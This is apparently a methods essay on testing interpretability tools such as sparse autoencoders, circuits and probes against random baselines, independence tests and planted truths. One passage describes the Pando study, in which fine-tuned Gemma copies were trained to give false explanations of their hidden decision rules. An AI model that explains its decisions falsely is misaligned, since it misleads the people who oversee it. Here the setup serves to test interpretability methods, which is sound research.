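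Three probing experiments show how much the choice of comparison matters. In the first, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. Every layer beat random guessing by a large margin, but none was significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies. These probes, on 1,000 sentences, therefore can't establish that BERT learned anything about sentiment, though it may have, since the later layers did show an upward trend.

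In the second experiment, on part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. As with control tasks, much of the apparent success came from information already in the words.

The third experiment probed Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of places. It kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variance in the coordinates that the probe predicts) of about 0.45. After random layers it fell to about 0.38, while the trained layers kept it slightly higher. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so the difference is real. But the word vectors already supply most of the geography that the probe reads, so it would be misleading to say that the layers "learned a map". A report therefore needs to give the size of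 the difference as well as the p-value.

### Randomising a model that supplies the prior

Full randomisation gives an ambiguous result when the explainer borrows structure from its target. Randomising the vision-language model behind S2AE, the SAE that groups patches by attention, changes both the activations and the attention that defines the groups. Suppose the match between latents and groups then falls from 0.6 to 0.4. This could mean that the trained activations contain these groups, or that trained attention produces groups that are easy for any latent to fit, for example because they are more compact.

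The invented scores below illustrate the problem. Only the activations affect the match in the first row, and only the groups affect it in the second.

| What affects the match | Both from the trained model | Both from the random model | Trained activations, random groups | Random activations, trained groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Groups | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

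Full randomisation gives only the first two scores, which are the same in both rows. Using more random models would make these scores more precise but couldn't tell the explanations apart.

The result is easier to interpret if the match stays at 0.6 in the random model. The penalty can then produce the match without any learned structure, so the score is no evidence that the groups are the model's own concepts. The test would also expose some copied structure. For example, the local replacement model in Anthropic's circuit tracing includes error terms, so it would match a random network exactly, just as it matches a trained one.

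The test can't run in full for some explainers. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of its target has to write sentences, and a copy of a random language model can't do that without learning language first. If the builder randomises only the target, the trained verbaliser may fail just because the activations are unfamiliar.

For a gradient-based prior, randomising only the layers after the SAE can help. This changes the gradients at the SAE's layer, and so the prior, but leaves the activations there intact. This method doesn't work for scores based on the model's loss, because randomising those layers makes the loss poor with or without the SAE.

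Korznikov and colleagues changed only the source of the random directions and kept the target model, data and training procedure the same, so they could attribute the rise in explained variance to the covariance. The third score in the table is the equivalent for groups taken from attention, and it requires randomising only the prior.

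## Scoring the explainer with information it has not used

Isolating the effect of a borrowed prior requires an *independence test*, because randomising the target model can't do it. An independence test scores the explainer with information that wasn't used to build it, and building includes tuning, choosing example images and naming latents. The least demanding of these tests reuse a finished SAE, and the most demanding require a model made for the test.

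### Groups from another source

The easiest test of S2AE's attention groups requires no training. Liao and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE, trained without these groups, had an overlap of 0.516 with them at layer 15. A researcher could score the same SAE against transplanted groups, made by laying the attention regions of one image over another image of the same size. Transplanted groups keep the sizes and shapes of real ones but don't follow the contents of the new image. If the overlap is still about 0.516, the shapes of the regions and the choice of the best match among 20 explain all of it. Shuffling individual patches would be a worse control because it scatters each group across the image, so a lower score would show only that latents tend to cover neighbouring patches.

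Retraining the SAE with other groups tests what the penalties add. Groups transplanted from a different image are too weak a baseline for this test, because the SAE can hardly learn them. It encodes each patch from that patch's activation alone, which contains no information about the other image's regions. The SAE could learn many groupings that depend on the picture itself, even one based only on colour. Better baselines are therefore groups of patches with similar colours, groups from an unrelated vision model such as DINOv2, and a fixed tiling of every image into 20 blocks. The SAE can learn the tiling to the extent that activations contain each patch's position.

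The researcher then scores every SAE against every set of groups. The next two tables use invented numbers, and the first shows a circular result.

| Groups used in training | Overlap with attention groups | Overlap with tiling | Overlap with DINOv2 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tiling | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| DINOv2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

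Each penalty raises the overlap with its own groups by 0.10 and leaves the other overlaps unchanged. The attention groups gain no more than the tiling, so the 0.60 shows only that the penalty works.

In the second table, the attention groups correspond to something in the activations.

| Groups used in training | Overlap with attention groups | Overlap with tiling | Overlap with DINOv2 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
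| None | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Attention | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tiling | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The SAE trained without groups already overlaps more with the attention groups (0.56) than with the tiling (0.48). The penalty raises the overlap by 0.10 for the attention groups but only 0.04 for the tiling. Training on DINOv2's groups also raises the overlap with the target's attention groups, from 0.56 to 0.61, although that training run did not use the target's attention.

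This pattern could also arise because both models group patches by visible edges and the latents follow the same edges. The researcher can check this on patches where the two groupings disagree. For example, attention might put a dog and its shadow in one group while DINOv2 separates them. If the latents of an ordinary SAE often cover both in such cases, that supports the attention groups in particular.

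The comparison is unfair if the penalty weights suit one set of groups better than another. If the weight is too low for the tiling, for example, the tiling's SAE would be close to an ordinary one, with good reconstruction and little overlap. One remedy is to adjust the weights until every SAE overlaps equally well with its own groups, then compare reconstruction errors at the same number of active latents. The errors then show how much reconstruction accuracy is lost by following each set of groups. This loss should be smallest for the attention groups if they are the model's own units.

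### Clusters in split data

A builder could instead keep the prior and test the explainer on new data. Splitting the data works when researchers select latents by their correlation with a label, but it can fail when they define groups by clustering.

In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) drew 100 points from a single normal distribution, so there were no true groups. They sorted the points into three clusters with agglomerative clustering, the kind of algorithm S2AE uses, and tested whether two of the clusters had different means. Over 2,000 simulated datasets, the ordinary test produced false positives far too often. The problem remained when they clustered only a training set, used a classifier to assign held-out points to those clusters, and ran the test on the held-out points alone.

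A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose we divide standard normal noise into two groups at zero, then apply the same cut-off to fresh noise. The fresh positive numbers average about 0.8 and the negative ones about −0.8. With 25 numbers in each group, an ordinary test puts this difference more than five standard errors from zero. The difference arises because we sorted the new numbers by their own values, even though the cut-off came from old data. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) also warns that sample splitting can't easily solve this problem for k-means, another common clustering algorithm.

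Gao and colleagues' solution is to compare the result only with datasets that would have produced the same clusters. They imagine moving two clusters closer together or further apart while everything else stays fixed, and find the set $\mathcal{S}$ of distances at which the algorithm would still return those two clusters. If $D$ is the distance between the cluster means when there is no true difference, and $d$ is the observed distance, then

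$$p = P(D \ge d \mid D \in \mathcal{S})$$

Suppose two clusters of ten points in a plane have means 3.0 apart, the noise has variance 1, and the algorithm would find these clusters only if their means were more than 2.8 apart. The ordinary p-value is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, but the p-value conditional on the algorithm finding these clusters is 0.055, because that condition already requires a distance above 2.8.

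The method assumes independent, normally distributed noise with a known variance. It also requires the dissimilarity of two observations to depend only on the difference between them. Attention weights come from products of queries and keys, so the method doesn't apply directly to S2AE's groups.

*Data thinning* avoids reassigning points by splitting each observation into two independent parts. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, give recipes for several distributions. For a normal observation $x$ with variance $\sigma^2$, an equal split is

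$$x^{(1)} = \frac{x}{2} + \eta, \qquad x^{(2)} = \frac{x}{2} - \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{4}\right)$$

If $x = 4$ and the random draw $\eta$ is 0.3, the two parts are $x/2 + \eta = 2.3$ and $x/2 - \eta = 1.7$. A researcher can cluster the observations using their first parts and test the clusters using their second parts. Every observation has a part in both sets, so the cluster assignments carry over.

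The parts are independent only if the researcher knows the variance. Neufeld and colleagues derive the covariance between the parts when the assumed variance is wrong. If the true variance is 4 and the researcher assumes 1, their formula gives the two parts a correlation of 0.6, so some of the noise that shaped the clusters is also in the test data.

Neufeld and colleagues apply thinning to noisy measurements of gene activity in single cells. A network normally produces the same activations each time it receives the same image, so there is no measurement noise to split. A researcher could treat the variation between slightly different crops of an image as noise, but would then need the full covariance matrix of that variation, which has thousands of rows.

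### New images, same heads

*Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that sample splitting and thinning are special cases of one scheme. Both produce statistically independent parts whose distributions depend on the same parameters. This is desirable when the researcher wants to learn about those parameters. But with a borrowed prior, both parts also share the same attention heads.

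Suppose some heads link the sky to a lake because both are blue. They will do this in both training and new photographs, so a latent that has learned to cover sky and lake will match the groups in either set.

Splitting the heads can expose such a match. The builder randomly divides each layer's heads into halves A and B, trains the SAE on groups from half A, and scores it against groups from half B. If only a few heads in half A link sky and lake, the latent will match half B's groups less well. The builder should also measure how much the two sets of groups overlap. If the overlap is 0.55, a latent that follows half A's groups perfectly can't be expected to score much above 0.55 against half B's.

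The two halves are not fully independent because heads in the same layer read the same activations. Attention sinks can also distort both sets of groups in the same way, so the builder has to deal with them before splitting the heads.

Splitting by layer protects against quirks of individual layers. For an SAE at layer 15, the builder could train on groups from layers 1 to 7 and score on groups from layers 8 to 15. But later layers receive much of what earlier ones wrote, so the two sets are not fully independent. With either kind of split, a large drop in the score is strong evidence that the match depended on particular heads or layers, while a stable score is weaker evidence that it didn't.

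### Labels from people

Human segmentation masks are outlines that people have drawn around objects. They don't depend on the target model's attention, so a builder who hasn't trained or tuned the explainer with them can use them for an independence test, as Mencattini and colleagues did with their spatial SAE.

For S2AE, the important comparison is between its overlap with the masks and that of an ordinary SAE and SAEs trained on colour groups or a tiling. If S2AE overlaps more than all of these, its attention groups have helped it find objects. This is good evidence about objects because no penalty rewarded agreement with the masks, but it doesn't show that the target model uses the latents.

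A low score is harder to interpret. Suppose a model has a latent for the places where things touch the ground. On a picture of a car, it covers four patches along the bottom of the car and four patches of road. If the car's mask has 12 patches, the overlap is $4/16$, or 0.25. Later layers may use this latent to determine whether the car is moving, but nobody drew a mask for the places where the car touches the ground. The low score refutes the claim that the latent represents cars, but not the claim that it represents something the model uses.

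*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) raises the same concern about tests that score SAEs against concepts such as the state of a board game or facts about a city. These concepts are meaningful to people but may not match the model's computations. The scale of the masks also affects the score. A dataset that outlines whole people will give a low score to a latent for hands, so it helps to score latents against both parts and wholes.

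### Predicting the effect of an edit

Editing the target model can test a claim without human labels, but almost any large edit changes the model's output in some way. The researcher should therefore first write down which latent to change and by how much, which answers should change, and which should stay the same. For a latent that supposedly represents dogs, the researcher might predict that removing it stops the model from naming the animal but doesn't affect its answer about the colour of the wall.

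The edit needs a control edit of the same size. If removing the latent changes the animal's name in 60 of 100 images, and removing a random direction of equal length changes it in 55, the latent itself accounts for little of the effect. A successful prediction can also be misleading if the edit activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as in the patching illusion.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests.

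The *equivalence* test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each input. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the circuit passes unless there is significant evidence against

$$\left| P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < 0.1$$

The circuit should beat the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores five points higher on half the inputs and five points lower on the other half would pass, while one that scores 0.01 points lower on every input would fail.

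The *independence* test removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the remainder's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores across inputs. "Independence" here refers only to the relation between these two sets of scores, not to whether the test used information that also shaped the circuit. A researcher could search for a circuit using the same inputs and ablations, and then pass the test with it.

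The *minimality* test looks for unnecessary connections. To estimate the typical effect of removing a useless connection, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and measure how much the score changes when they remove one of the added connections. If removing one of the circuit's own connections has no larger effect, the circuit isn't minimal.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from known programs, including the one that computes the share of characters that are "x".

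| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass. The other four failed, but two of them, the name and year circuits, still matched the full model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections did. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the name circuit's connections and 50% of the year circuit's with little effect on the match, so neither circuit precisely identifies the connections behind that behaviour.

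Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no failure in the data, which is more likely with few inputs. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss real failures. They found that the damage from removing a circuit can be misleading. When they replaced signals with ones from altered inputs, removing the name or year circuit did more damage than removing the complete model, but this did not happen with zero ablation.

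### Edits with a known right answer

Makelov and colleagues found a way to check edits against a correct result. They used the sentences behind the name circuit, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order of the names. For each value of an attribute, they computed a direction from labelled sentences. The direction for "Mary" as the next name is

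$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{next name is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[h]$$

To change Mary to Anna, the edit adds $u_{\text{Anna}} - u_{\text{Mary}}$ to the activation. The correct result comes from running the model on a real sentence with Anna in Mary's place and copying that activation. An edit succeeds if it leads to the same next word as the copied activation. These supervised directions show what is possible with the labels, so they set a realistic standard for SAEs trained without labels.

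To keep the comparison fair, Makelov and colleagues allowed an SAE to change only two latents, typically removing one and adding another. TopK SAEs trained on these sentences came close to the supervised directions, while ordinary SAEs did much worse. SAEs trained on general text did worse still. An SAE with frozen random directions scored much lower than a trained one, so the test detects learning.

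A high success rate doesn't show that an edit changed only the intended attribute. An SAE might have a separate latent for every combination of the three attributes. Swapping two of these latents would replace the whole representation, even if the researcher wanted to change only one name. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the original reconstruction each edit removes.

The attributes came from the study that found the name circuit, and that circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' idealised tests. The attributes can still be right, because an incomplete circuit can reveal what information matters, and Makelov and colleagues checked separately that editing the three attributes controls the model's answers. But the attributes are well-supported conclusions about the model rather than facts known in advance.

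### Planted features

Researchers know the correct explanation when they build it in themselves, as a *planted truth*. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time, and some are far more common than others. Many belong to hierarchies, like "dog" under "animal", where the narrower feature can be active only if the broader one is. Others tend to occur together.

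Researchers trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each. For every latent, they found the true feature with the most similar direction and measured how well the latent's activity predicted that feature's activity. The best type had an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in a simple form and the SAEs missed some of it.

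Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit the remaining error, had the best reconstruction but did poorly at finding the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the true features less well. With real activations, a researcher would have seen only the rise in explained variance, because the true features are unknown.

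Stronger correlations between features also raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite earlier evidence that SAEs mix correlated features into one latent. Borrowing co-activation from the target, through a penalty that favours latents that fire together, could make such mixtures more likely while the reconstruction looks good.

Planted features can test the scores too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used a perfect explainer whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most common true features. In SCR, a common benchmark, researchers train a classifier on data where two properties always coincide, such as profession and gender, then measure how much of the resulting bias disappears when they remove a few latents. The perfect explainer scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When researchers removed 500 latents instead of 10, SAEs with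 directions closer to the true ones tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

Sparse probing did much better, but it stopped distinguishing between good SAEs. With 16 latents per classifier, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although the average similarity of an SAE's directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Researchers can also test an explainer with a borrowed prior on synthetic data where the claim is false. For S2AE, they would generate patch activations from known features whose regions are unrelated to the attention groups, then train with the usual penalties. The rise in overlap on this data would show how much agreement the penalties can create when the groups are wrong. This gives a rough estimate of $P(S \mid \text{not } C)$, the probability of the score if the claim is false, which is otherwise hard to obtain.

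### Planted rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of the language model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the facts. Some copies also learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and some received no training in explaining.

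A stronger language model then received ten of a copy's decisions and, except in the baseline, the output of one interpretability tool. It had to work out the rule, and another model applied its answer to 90 new cases. The baseline is necessary because a capable model can guess many rules from examples alone. The table shows the percentage of new decisions predicted correctly.

| Extra information | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
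|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a gradient-based method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

The logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into scores for output words, gave no reliable improvement. Neither did SAE latents or circuit tracing. Gradient-based methods helped consistently, though each average is uncertain by about two points either way.

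They were better at finding the relevant facts than at recovering the full rule. Among copies without explanation training, RelP raised the F1 score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4. Zhong and colleagues also found that whether the rule used a fact explained an additional 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only an additional 0.1% of the variation in scores from SAE latents chosen by gradient. The planted rule did not come from gradients, so this is independent evidence that gradients carry information about what affects a decision.

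The weak result for SAEs is limited in scope because the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Gemma before Zhong and colleagues planted any rules. These SAEs could not have learned directions that the fine-tuning created. The same is true of the transcoders used for circuit tracing. An SAE trained on each fine-tuned copy might do better.

### From planted truth to real models

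Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on their data is unlikely to work on a language model, because their data satisfy the assumption behind SAEs that features are directions. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about their simple rules. The argument is persuasive for failures that come from a method's basic design, but less so for failures that depend on the details of the artificial data.

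Success on synthetic data transfers less well to real models. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so nobody knows which values to use in the synthetic data. The artificial features in SynthSAEBench are also all single directions, which would put an explainer designed for rings or other shapes at a disadvantage. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that their benchmark reproduces several known patterns from real models, including the gap between SAEs and supervised probes. That is encouraging, but they knew the patterns beforehand, so it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new SAE.

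The choice of synthetic data can affect the result a great deal. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the correlation between SCR and the true quality of the SAEs ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable versions of the data. A researcher who had tried only one version could have concluded that SCR was excellent or that it was useless. It is therefore better to plant several truths, including some that violate the explainer's assumptions.

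### A protocol for the attention-grouped SAE

For S2AE at layer 15, a modest version of these tests requires training 15 SAEs, three for each of five conditions. The builder decides everything in the table before looking at any scores.

| Part | What the builder writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | The activations at layer 15 follow the attention groups more closely than position, colour or general visual similarity can explain |
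| Withheld signal | Half of the attention heads in layers 1 to 15, and all human masks; neither plays any part in training, tuning, choosing examples or naming latents |
| Controls | SAEs trained on a tiling, on colour groups, on DINOv2's groups and without groups, all with the same number of active latents |
| Result against the claim | Following the attention groups costs as much reconstruction as following colour or DINOv2 groups, or the gain in overlap disappears with groups from the withheld heads |

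Before training any SAE on groups, the builder removes attention sinks if blocking them doesn't harm the model, then scores an ordinary SAE against both the real attention groups and the transplanted ones. If the ordinary SAE matches both equally well, that is already evidence against the claim. The builder then adjusts the penalty weights so that each SAE trained on groups matches its own groups equally well, and compares the reconstruction errors.

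Mixed results can support a smaller claim. If attention groups do better than the tiling but no better than colour groups, the activations follow something visible in the image, but attention adds nothing to the explanation. If S2AE does well on every test except overlap with the human masks, the results still support the claim about the activations, but they don't justify calling the groups objects.

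None of these results would show that later layers use the groups. To claim that, the builder has to predict which answers will change after removing a latent from its region. The builder should also predict how much larger the effect will be than that of removing an equally strong latent from a control SAE.
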